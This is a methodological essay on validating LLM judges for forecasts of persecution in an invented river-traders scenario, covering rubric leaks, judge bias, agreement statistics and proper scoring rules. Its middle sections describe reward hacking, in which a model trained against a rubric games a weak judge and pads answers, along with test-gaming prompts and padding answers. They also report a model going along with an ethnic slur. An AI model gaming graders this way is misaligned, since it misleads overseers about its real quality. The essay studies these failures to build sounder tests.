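Three checks can catch most of these errors. In the first, a second rewriter from another developer works on the same answers, and a person reviews any pair of lists that differ. This finds careless mistakes, but not habits the two models share, such as avoiding the word "kill".

People should therefore also compare a sample of original answers with their rewritten versions, and mark every event that the rewriter added, dropped, softened or made more certain. Half the sample should be loaded answers, where errors are more likely. Even if 100 comparisons turn up no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Some evidence for using people comes from a similar task, judging whether a news summary is consistent with its source. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026)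 compared how people and 17 fairly small models rated news summaries, and counted a rating task as hard when scores strayed far from what a statistical model predicted. Judging consistency was hard for the models in 74.7 per cent of cases and for people in 50.8 per cent.

The last check is to score every answer before and after rewriting. The judge gave the original B 7 points and the original C 9. If both get 7 after rewriting, the rewriter has removed a vocabulary effect of 2 points. If C drops to 4 while B stays at 7, the rewriter has probably lost one of C's predictions. B serves as a control because it has no loaded words to remove, so if its score also drops, rewriting is changing scores for some other reason.

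### Testing for euphemism first

Both models have to understand euphemism, or a forecaster who describes a massacre politely will get no credit for predicting it. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* suggests that models differ greatly in this ability. One group of its test conversations contained ethnic slurs and other coded language, such as "inyenzi" (cockroaches) for Tutsi. The best models failed none of these, while Grok 4 failed 60 per cent. In one, a user planning medical aid in Myanmar referred to the Rohingya by a slur and treated their name for themselves as a false claim. Grok 4 did not object to the slur and called the name Rohingya a point of contention.

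These figures are only a rough guide to whether a model understands coded language. Only seriously insensitive replies counted as failures, so Grok 4 may have recognised some of the slurs and gone along with the user anyway, and the best models may have missed some slurs without failing. Each model also seems to have had only about 15 conversations of this kind. Still, the gap between 0 and 60 per cent is too large for a tester to assume that any capable model is suitable.

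A tester can check a candidate model with pairs of sentences whose meanings are settled in advance. The model should report that soldiers will force the traders out when given "The army will clear the river towns of traders", but report nothing about traders when given "The army will clear the river towns of mud". Models that detect persecution in both sentences or in neither are equally unsuitable.

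Invented societies add a difficulty because their slurs are new to every model. Suppose the newspapers in the account call the traders "silt", and a forecast reads, "By spring the army will dredge out the silt." A reader of the account can see that this probably predicts an expulsion, but a rewriter given only the forecast would write a sentence about river maintenance. The tester can avoid this by giving the rewriter a short list of the account's names for the group.

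### Why agreement between judges is not enough

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer the same score each time. It is valid here if its scores measure whether the predicted events are right. A judge that gave every answer 6 out of 10 would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its scores would not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found less extreme examples among 21 LLM judges, using about 541,000 judgements. The judges had to choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency when it repeated the task. But when the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen it half the time. It was consistent partly because it repeated the same bias, and a judge that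 always adds 2 points for "dehumanisation" would be equally consistent.

Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports high consistency also test for position bias. For a judge that scores one forecast at a time, the equivalent test is to change the wording but keep the events the same, as in the two-by-two test. It is better to measure a bias than to assume it from older work, because Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their judges, although earlier studies had found a substantial one.

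*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows another way reliability statistics can mislead. KR-20, a standard one, depends largely on the set of answers being judged. In the paper's example, KR-20 is 0.52, and a judge that made no errors would get the same figure. A tester who used it to choose between two judges could end up comparing the sets of forecasts they scored rather than the judges.

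Using several judges helps when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose three judges each wrongly give credit to 20 per cent of answers like A. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same answer only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if all three learned the same association, perhaps from the same texts, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent.

LLM judges seem to share many of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper classifiers on work that people had also graded. On all seven sets with graded scales, the automatic judges' grades agreed more with each other than with the human grades. Where one classifier was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors had been unrelated. More expensive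 models from the same developers repeated those errors.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found something similar with legal reasoning. Three LLM judges and three people rated models' analyses of human rights cases, and agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the people. Yet each LLM judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, between 0.16 and 0.33. The people agreed so little that their average is a shaky standard, but the LLM judges' better agreement with each other clearly did not come from matching it.

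Repeated runs of a single judge are even weaker evidence. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* reports an alpha of 0.810 across five runs of one judge model, which shows that the judge scores consistently. According to the paper, the judge may share blind spots with the models it grades. Two peacebuilding practitioners also scored a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's scores, which is a more useful check.

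A stricter voting rule may help in some cases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges were all more lenient about the safety of medical answers than the stricter of two clinicians. Requiring the judges to be unanimous looked better than a majority vote, though the sample had only 50 answers. Unanimity would keep answer A from earning points when only one judge favors it, but it would not correct an association that all the judges share.

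### Checking the judge against people

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, used blinded human raters to check the LLM judge in Prophet Arena, a test in which models forecast prediction-market events. The judge rated the reasoning behind the forecasts from 1 to 5 on five criteria. People then rated 170 of the same explanations with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had scored them. The human and LLM ratings differed by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94 per cent of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's.

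Yang and colleagues do not report how much of this apparently close agreement chance would produce. A person and a judge who each gave 3s and 4s at random, in equal numbers, would differ by 0.5 points on average and never by more than one point. Prophet Arena's ratings were more varied than this, so the real agreement was probably better than chance, but the published figures don't show by how much. In the human rights study, the annotators were within a point of each other 87 to 91 per cent of the time, yet their alpha on comprehensiveness was only 0.09. The Prophet Arena check also covered only the quality of the reasoning, not whether the predictions were correct.

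Validating a judge of social forecasts requires at least two people to code the answers independently. They should read the original answers, because the rewritten ones may contain the rewriter's mistakes. They should not know the hypothesis, the model that wrote each answer or the judge's score, and nobody should code both the plain and the loaded version of the same forecast. For each event in the reference outcome, they mark yes or no for whether the answer predicts it. They also list any other events it predicts.

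Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. If each coder says yes 10 per cent of the time, by chance they would both say yes in 1 per cent of cases and both say no in 81 per cent, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 per cent of decisions, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and can be used with more than two coders or with scores on a scale.

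On the best-known of their three tests, Norman and colleagues found that every judge's percentage agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 84.9 per cent agreement. Chance doesn't seem to explain all of this gap, because Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third, which would make kappa 0.77. Their percentages also leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas apparently include them. Anyone who publishes both figures should calculate them from the same cases.

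Evaluators should compare the coders with each other before comparing them with the judge. If two coders cannot agree on whether "officials will restrict the traders' movements" predicts the pass system, the instructions need revising, and the judge's disagreement with either coder is little evidence against the judge.

The disagreements between judge and coders should then be sorted by wording. Suppose the coders have settled on an agreed answer for 100 decisions about plain forecasts and 100 about loaded ones, with these invented results:

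| | Plain forecasts | Loaded forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and coders agree | 90 | 80 |
| Only the judge gives credit | 5 | 18 |
| Only the coders give credit | 5 | 2 |

The judge agrees with the coders on 85 per cent of decisions, but its errors on loaded forecasts mostly favour the forecaster. It is too generous on these nine times as often as it is too strict, whereas on plain forecasts the two errors are equally common. Someone should read the 18 overly generous decisions on loaded forecasts individually to find out which words or events the judge rewarded.

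Human coders have biases too. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied explanations that people wrote for their forecasts in a geopolitical tournament. Other people's ratings of those explanations had a correlation of 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. A language model also checked the explanations for 60 reasoning patterns, and a score built from those patterns had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy. In a second set of forecasts, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the model-based score did.

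This is a good reason to ask coders whether an answer predicts a particular event, rather than how insightful it is, and to test them for the vocabulary effect. If one group credits the loaded forecasts more often than another group credits plain versions of the same forecasts, the coders, too, are responding to the wording. A judge that agreed with them closely would probably have the same bias.

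## How rubrics and judge prompts leak loaded terms

A leak occurs when a loaded term reaches the judge or the forecaster through a rubric, prompt or option list. It can spoil a test even if the judge applies every instruction correctly. For example, a tester may remove the loaded words from every answer but then give the judge a rubric with the line "Mentions the risk of genocide", so the judge has to look for the kind of word the tester removed.

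### Leaks to the judge and leaks to the forecaster

A judge leak comes from the rubric or the judge's prompt and changes what the judge looks for. Suppose a rubric awards three points for mentioning the risk of genocide. Answer A gets those points for opening with "Genocide is coming", while answer B gets none of them for correctly predicting the passes and the lost licences.

A forecaster leak comes from something the forecaster reads before answering, such as the task title, a worked example, the grading criteria or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question). Suppose the account of the river traders is titled "Genocide Early Warning Test" and the system prompt begins, "You are an expert on mass atrocities." A model that would otherwise have written B now has a strong hint about the kind of answer the tester wants. Answer options and the names of data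 fields can give the same hint. For example, a required field called "atrocity_type" makes it hard for the forecaster to answer without naming an atrocity.

The forecaster may change only its wording, turning B into C. Event coding can handle this because the predicted events are the same. But the forecaster may also change its prediction, turning B into A. No scoring method can undo that, because A actually predicts extermination. The forecaster would get a low score for a mistake that the title helped to cause.

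A tester can measure the effect of a loaded title by running the same account many times under that title and under a neutral one, such as "Forecast 14". If, in a hypothetical test, 3 of 50 answers predict killing under the neutral title and 15 of 50 do under the loaded one, the loaded title has raised the rate from 6 to 30 per cent.

Plain wording in a rubric helps keep loaded terms from influencing the judge, but it is not enough to protect a forecaster that can see the rubric. "Predicts that officials will require a travel pass" contains no loaded term, yet it gives the answer to any forecaster that reads it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much visible criteria can help in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 300 medical and 300 science questions, with and without the grading criteria in its system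 prompt. Without any training, seeing the criteria raised its average score from 0.25 to 0.75 out of 1 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. The prompt also told the model to follow the criteria closely, so a single loaded word in a title would presumably raise scores much less. Still, the forecaster should see only the account, the question, the period and neutral rules such as a limit of three predictions.

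### Rewriting a bad rubric

A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a mention of genocide. A claim criterion tests whether the answer predicts a particular event, such as a new restriction on movement, and correctly states who will impose it and when. An error criterion deducts points for wrong predictions.

The invented rubric below relies mostly on presence criteria. The scores are what a judge would give if it applied each line literally and made no mistakes.

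| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the risk of genocide | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies dehumanisation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conveys the gravity of the traders' situation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicts new restrictions on the traders | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Does not play down the danger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **3** | **7** | **0** |

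Answer A scores highest even though it includes neither reference event. Vocabulary accounts for a 4-point difference between B and C, and a better judge would not reduce it, because the rubric itself awards those points for tone.

The rubric line "Mentions the risk of genocide" should be removed, because the reference outcome contains no killing. In a scenario where soldiers did kill members of the group, the line could become "Predicts that soldiers will kill members of the group within six months". A tester who also wants the model's estimate of how likely a massacre is can ask for a probability separately.

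"Identifies dehumanisation" should go too. If the reference included a press campaign, a claim criterion could be "Predicts that newspapers will compare the traders to vermin". The original line also leaves too much to the judge's interpretation, since one judge might count only vermin imagery as dehumanisation while another counts the household register. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias, with key terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions understand these terms differently, so a judge model has to decide what they mean in borderline cases.

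Adding examples to a rubric line can make it easier to satisfy. The grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used do not require an answer to include every example after "such as". Under that rule, an answer could earn full credit for "Identifies warning signs such as dehumanisation, segregation and expropriation" with the single word "dehumanisation".

"Conveys the gravity of the traders' situation" has no replacement, because it concerns only tone.

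"Predicts new restrictions on the traders" does test a claim, but a curfew or a closed river would satisfy it. It can be split into four lines:

- Predicts that the traders will need a pass or permit to travel (4 points).
- Names officials as the people who will impose this requirement (1 point).
- Predicts that the traders will lose their licences to sell (4 points).
- Names the market authority or another public body as the one that will cancel them (1 point).

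These lines cover events within six months. If an answer gives no date, the judge uses the period in the question.

"Does not play down the danger" penalizes D for being too hopeful but not A for being too grim. An error criterion can treat them alike by taking off 2 points for each predicted action towards the traders that is missing from the reference. The simplest way is for the judge to list all the predicted actions and a program to do the subtraction, which also avoids a rubric line containing "not". *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of rubric wording in Korean support dialogues, treats negations, conditions and exceptions in rubric lines as a risk to reliable judging.

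| Answer | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A, loaded and wrong | 8 | −2 |
| B, plain and right | 3 | 10 |
| C, loaded and right | 7 | 10 |
| D, plain and wrong | 0 | −2 |

A loses 2 points for the extermination, and D loses 2 for the return of the boats. An answer that names officials but predicts only the passes gets 5. One that predicts everything in B but adds an expulsion from the capital gets 8. The difference in score that vocabulary causes between B and C falls from 4 points to 0 if the judge applies the new lines correctly.

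### Training a model against a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when training strongly rewards a model for satisfying a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, on medical and science questions that each had their own list of criteria. A judge model checked every answer against the list and supplied the reward. This judge was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers for comparison, but their grades did not affect training.

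At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and they called a credit incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the incorrect share of new credits rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, so exploitation was much less common but did not stop.

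Across all runs, there were 53,447 incorrect credits. The most common error, at 32.9 per cent, was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. In another 21.1 per cent ("topical alignment" in the paper), the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. In 17.9 per cent, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated, and in 16.6 per cent, a required reason or qualification was missing. Language models sorted the errors into these types, so the exact shares are less certain than the count.

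All of these could happen with the river traders. A judge might give full credit for "predicts travel passes and the loss of licences" to an answer that mentions only the passes, which is one reason to split such lines. It might count "The regime will tighten its grip on the traders" as a prediction of passes because both concern control. It might also reason that a government planning to exterminate the traders would restrict their travel first, and so give A credit for a pass system it never mentions. Topical alignment is especially worrying because atrocity vocabulary makes almost any sentence look relevant to persecution.

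GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A tester who uses a stronger judge can therefore expect fewer errors, but of the same types.

The other problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found persisted with a stronger judge. They had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the original, untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On a 7-point scale, their ratings without the rubric put the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

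The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight was presence-based, rewarding answers for containing something. Only 8.6 per cent was absence-based, penalising errors or unwanted content, and the rest fitted neither class. During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Listing facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based judging, treats this problem as inherent in rubrics, because listing what judges should attend to also permits them to ignore everything else.

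The figure of 90.2 per cent needs some care, because the paper uses "presence-based" broadly. Criteria that required specific assertions, such as a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, had 49.4 per cent of all the weight, and those that only required a mention of a topic had 3.3 per cent. The claim criteria in the rewritten river rubric would also count as presence-based.

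But training raised satisfaction of some kinds of presence criteria more than others, by 12.5 percentage points for specific assertions, 23.4 for topic mentions and 34.9 for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. A model can add a disclaimer to any medical answer without knowing more medicine, much as a forecaster can express horror in any answer about a minority. This suggests that claim criteria are harder to exploit than criteria about topic or tone. Claim criteria can still reward an answer for making many claims, so the river rubric also needs an error criterion.

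The 78.4 per cent figure may overstate how much worse the trained model was. The judges without the rubric were still told to rate long lists containing several errors below shorter, accurate answers, which favoured the original model's style. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, where presence-based criteria had 76.1 per cent of the weight. On 33 per cent of HealthBench prompts with a clear winner, judging with the rubric favoured the trained model while judging without it favoured the original, compared with 70 per cent in the main test. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training configuration only once, and they describe the link between presence criteria and worse answers as a correlation.

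A test that scores each forecast once does not train a model, so the judges' initial errors apply to it but the rising error rates do not. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that most of the panel rejected in 10.3 per cent of medical decisions and 19.8 per cent of science decisions, compared with 4.8 and 5.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. An unbalanced rubric also does harm from the first answer scored with it, as the river example shows.

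A team can also optimise for a test without training the model. If it tries forty system prompts on the river traders scenario and keeps the highest-scoring one, it may only have found the prompt that produces the most talk of genocide. Developers may also later use a published rubric as a training reward. Testers should therefore keep some scenarios and their rubrics private.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

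If a judge compares each answer with each criterion, its verdicts should be hard to predict from the criteria alone. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with two sets of rubrics, one from HealthBench. Four models answered the HealthBench questions, and a judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the verdicts from the wording of the criteria, without the questions or answers.

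On HealthBench, the classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a classifier that always gave the same verdict would score 0.5. Criteria that received "not met" were longer on average and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

This could happen even if the judge was unbiased and every verdict was correct, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a classifier could learn which from their wording. For the river traders, most answers will fail "Names the market authority as the body that will cancel the licences", while many will pass "Predicts new restrictions on the traders".

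Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests that limited how much difficulty could vary. In one, they had another model write one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge accepted the good answer and rejected the bad one in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs, did the reverse in 17.8 per cent, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25 per cent of pairs right and 25 per cent backwards, so the judge did not do much better than chance.

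In the other test, they kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8 per cent of pairs when the answers came from one model, Gemma, and in 32.2 per cent when they came from another, LLaMA. These figures look worse than the first result but are harder to interpret, because in most pairs (82.4 per cent for Gemma and 64.7 per cent for LLaMA) the judge returned "not met" both times, which can be correct. Answer A, for example, meets neither "Predicts that officials will introduce passes" nor its reversal, "Predicts that officials will abolish passes". The researchers checked by hand that the criteria had opposite meanings, but an answer that doesn't mention the subject can still fail both.

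The judge in these experiments was also small, with 7 billion parameters. Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity is not the problem, but they did not test a larger judge that could confirm this. They do not claim to have shown that rubric wording causes the verdicts. Their results are a good reason to test a judge before using it, especially a small one, but we cannot tell from them how the word "genocide" in a criterion would affect its verdicts.

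There is also evidence that judges respond to what their instructions mean. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that decide whether content breaks a safety policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. Moving an exception elsewhere in the policy, which should have changed no verdicts, changed 6 to 9 per cent. If judges were similarly sensitive to the wording of a rubric for the river traders, most verdicts would be sound, but differences of a few points between forecasters would mean little.

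### Score order, marked examples and roles

Parts of a judge's prompt that contain no loaded words can still change scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. On one set of answers, this changed 23.6 per cent of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2 per cent of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. It also slightly improved both models' correlation with human scores on that set, so the usual order is not necessarily more accurate.

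Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that the order of the score options can decide which answer wins. When they averaged rankings over ten orders instead of using only the usual one, the top answer changed on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts, depending on the judge and the test. The order of the criteria also had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, shifting scores by up to 0.80 points on a 5-point scale. Instructing the judge to ignore the order of the score options made almost no difference, so a line such as "Ignore emotional language" may not fix the vocabulary effect either. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with people, and averaging over three achieved about 70 per cent of that improvement.

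A marked example has a larger effect. When Li and colleagues added a reference answer with a score of 5, 45.5 per cent of GPT-4o's scores changed. The changes were mostly improvements, since full-mark references gave among the best agreement with human scores. References marked from 1 to 4 tended to pull other scores towards their own mark, at least for some judges. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that reference answers generally made judges more accurate on ordinary answers but less accurate on answers altered to exploit a bias. A tester who shows the judge a full-mark answer for the river traders should therefore use B, because C might lead the judge to count "sickening" and "dehumanisation" towards a 5.

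The role in the prompt may matter even more. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Changing the model's role from the start-up's founder to an environmental activist moved the result by 85 percentage points. Asking which plan was better written, instead of more likely to succeed, moved it by about 13 points. Replacing words with synonyms moved it by only 3 points, which could have been chance, while rearranging the clauses moved it by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings.

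All of those figures come from a single pair of plans, so their sizes may not apply elsewhere. But a judge told to act as "a genocide scholar" could plausibly read the river answers differently from one told to act as "a clerk who compares forecasts with a list of events". The clerk's role is safer because the comparison requires no view about how persecution usually develops.

### Remedies and their limits

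One remedy is to make the judge support each credit with a quotation. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist and requires the judge to cite evidence from the answer for its decisions. Where possible, a program checks the citations against the text. A final stage adjusts the scores to match a set of human scores. For the river traders, the judge would have to find words such as "carry a pass to travel between towns" before crediting the pass system. Answer A contains nothing the judge could quote, so the judge would find it much harder to credit A with an unstated prediction.

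The evidence for the quotation step by itself is modest. When Hong and colleagues removed it, agreement with human scores fell on all four of their tests. On student essays, agreement fell from 0.708 to 0.683, where 1 is perfect, but the standard error of the lower figure was 0.041, so the fall could be chance. They also note that their system cannot correct a flawed rubric. If a rubric item is "Mentions the risk of genocide", a judge can quote "Genocide is coming" from a forecast as evidence and award the point.

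Another remedy is to vary the criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence as Mahmoud and colleagues, but in Qwen3, a newer generation of Qwen models. As training went on, the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell. They then left out a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any one criterion. This raised the stronger judge's score late in training by up to 3 percentage points on a medical test and 7 on a science test, although one of the smallest models gained nothing from one setting. They also tried dropping similar criteria together, because if only one of two near-duplicates is dropped, the other can still reward the same trick.

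Even without training a model, a tester can vary the criteria to find out which lines decide the ranking. In the bad river rubric, A leads with 8 points to C's 7 and B's 3. Without "Mentions the risk of genocide", A drops to 5 and C takes the lead. The lines on genocide, dehumanisation and gravity all reward alarm, so the tester should also try removing them together. B and C then tie on 3 points, A has 1 and D has 0. If removing one line or a group of similar lines changes the winner, the tester should examine those lines closely.

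Asking a language model to clarify a rubric is less promising. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A clearer definition of "conveys gravity" might make every judge reward the same adjectives.

It may be better to have fewer criteria and a good reference. In his study of exam grading, Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answer, and nothing measurable changed. When he removed the official answer as well, reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 and scores rose. For the river traders, a plain list of the two reference events, with rules for matching them, might replace most of the rubric. The list has to be worded as plainly as the criteria, because a reference that called the passes "a dehumanising measure" could make C look like the closer match.

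A few simple checks can reveal a judge leak in any rubric before forecasters take the test. The tester can submit an answer about something else, such as "The winter will be dry". Any points it gets are unearned, and under the bad rubric it might get one for not playing down the danger. The tester can also submit a sentence made from the rubric's own words: "The traders face a grave risk of genocide and dehumanisation." This makes no definite prediction, yet it gets 8 points under the bad rubric, as many as answer A, compared with 0 under the rewritten rubric.

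Some scoring systems resist this kind of padding. When Walsh and Ivan added a statement of the skill under test to each student's answer, the average score only changed from 3.11 to 3.09 out of 5. But their system used a rating scale for personal skills, with no line awarding points for naming the skill. A judge whose rubric includes the line "Identifies dehumanisation" would be right to credit an answer for using the word.

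A tester with many scenarios can also repeat Bagaria and colleagues' experiment on the new rubric. Along with larger classifiers, they used a simple one based on word counts, which runs easily on an ordinary computer. The tester would train it on the criteria from some scenarios and use it to predict the judge's verdicts in others. Fifty scenarios with ten criteria each would give only 500 criteria, compared with roughly 43,000 in their main dataset, so a weak result would not prove the rubric safe. A strong result could come from differences in difficulty.

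The tester can separate the effect of wording from that of difficulty by writing each criterion twice, for example "Predicts that the traders will need a pass to travel" and "Predicts the dehumanising requirement that the traders carry a pass to travel". The judge applies the two versions to the same answers in separate sessions. Both versions require the same event, so answers B and C should pass each one and A and D should fail each one. If B fails or A passes only the loaded version, the word "dehumanising" has probably changed the verdict. Repeated runs can show whether the difference is more than chance.

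## Scoring probabilities over possible trajectories

Rubrics and judge prompts can pass loaded terms to a judge because the judge has to grade prose. If the forecaster answers in probabilities, there is no prose to grade. For the river traders, the test's author could define five possible trajectories over the next six months, ordered from mildest to gravest, and ask for the probability of each. If more than one happens, the gravest counts, so there is always exactly one outcome.

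Here are two invented forecasts.

| Trajectory | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Easing | 0.05 | 0 |
| No change | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| New legal restriction | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Forced movement or detention | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Mass killing | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The passes and the lost licences are new legal restrictions, so the outcome is the third trajectory. Q roughly expresses answer A as probabilities, with half on mass killing. Neither forecast can contain "sickening" or "dehumanisation", although the names of the options can still influence the probabilities a model gives.

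### Three proper scores

Let *p*ⱼ be the probability a forecaster gives to trajectory *j*, and let *o*ⱼ be 1 for the trajectory that happens and 0 for the others. The multi-class Brier score adds up the squared gaps:

Brier = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)²

For P this is 0.05² + 0.25² + 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.05², or 0.41.

The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*) for the trajectory that happened, whatever the forecaster gave to the rest. P gave it 0.45 and scores 0.80.

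The ranked probability score adds up the squared differences between P's running totals and the outcome's. P's total is 0.05 after easing, 0.30 after no change, 0.75 after new legal restriction and 0.95 after forced movement. The outcome's totals at the same points are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences are 0.0025, 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.0025.

| Score (lower is better) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
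| Brier | 0.41 | 1.065 |
| Logarithmic | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Ranked probability | 0.1575 | 0.8925 |

All three are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster who reports anything other than its real beliefs expects a worse score (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026, *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*).

To see why, suppose the forecaster believes the probabilities are *b*ⱼ and reports *p*ⱼ. Its expected Brier score is

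Σ (*p*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)² + 1 − Σ *b*ⱼ²

The report affects only the first sum, which is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probabilities *b*ⱼ but reports *p*ⱼ lowers their expected score by Σ *b*ⱼ ln(*b*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ), called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative, because ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

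The ranked score adds up the squared errors on four yes-or-no questions, such as "Will things get no worse than a new legal restriction?" The forecaster's answer to each question is a running total of their probabilities, and an honest total gives the best expected score. The four totals determine all five probabilities, so forecasters can get the best expected score on every question only by reporting all five honestly.

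A score can look reasonable and still be improper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better result by stating a probability they don't believe. In *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), models forecast real social events with the names and dates changed, and the main score is the absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so smaller is better. A model that believes there is a 5 per cent chance of killing expects an average gap of 0.095 if it says so and 0.05 if it says zero. The score therefore encourages it to hide a risk that a relief agency would want to know about. Wang and colleagues also rescored the answers with Brier and logarithmic scores, which are proper, and the ranking of the models in that test did not change.

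One outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If the army had killed the traders, Q would have had a Brier score of 0.365 and P a score of 1.21. A tester therefore has to average scores over many scenarios.

### Choosing between proper scores

The true probabilities do best on average under any proper score, but different proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, give the example of an event with a 70 per cent chance. A forecast of 79 per cent does better on average than one of 60 per cent under the quadratic score, but worse under the logarithmic score.

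This matters for mass killing because its probability is usually small. Suppose the real chance is 3 per cent and a forecaster says 0.5 per cent. An agency that acts on any risk above 1 per cent would not act. The Brier score penalizes this error exactly as much as a forecast of 47.5 per cent when the real chance is 50 per cent, since the gap is 2.5 percentage points in both cases. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the error about the rare event is about 23 times as large.

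The logarithmic score becomes infinite when an outcome occurs that the forecaster gave zero probability. Q gave easing no chance, so if the government had returned the boats, no later success could have repaired Q's average. The usual precaution is to set a minimum probability for every option, perhaps 0.1 per cent, which the tester should announce beforehand.

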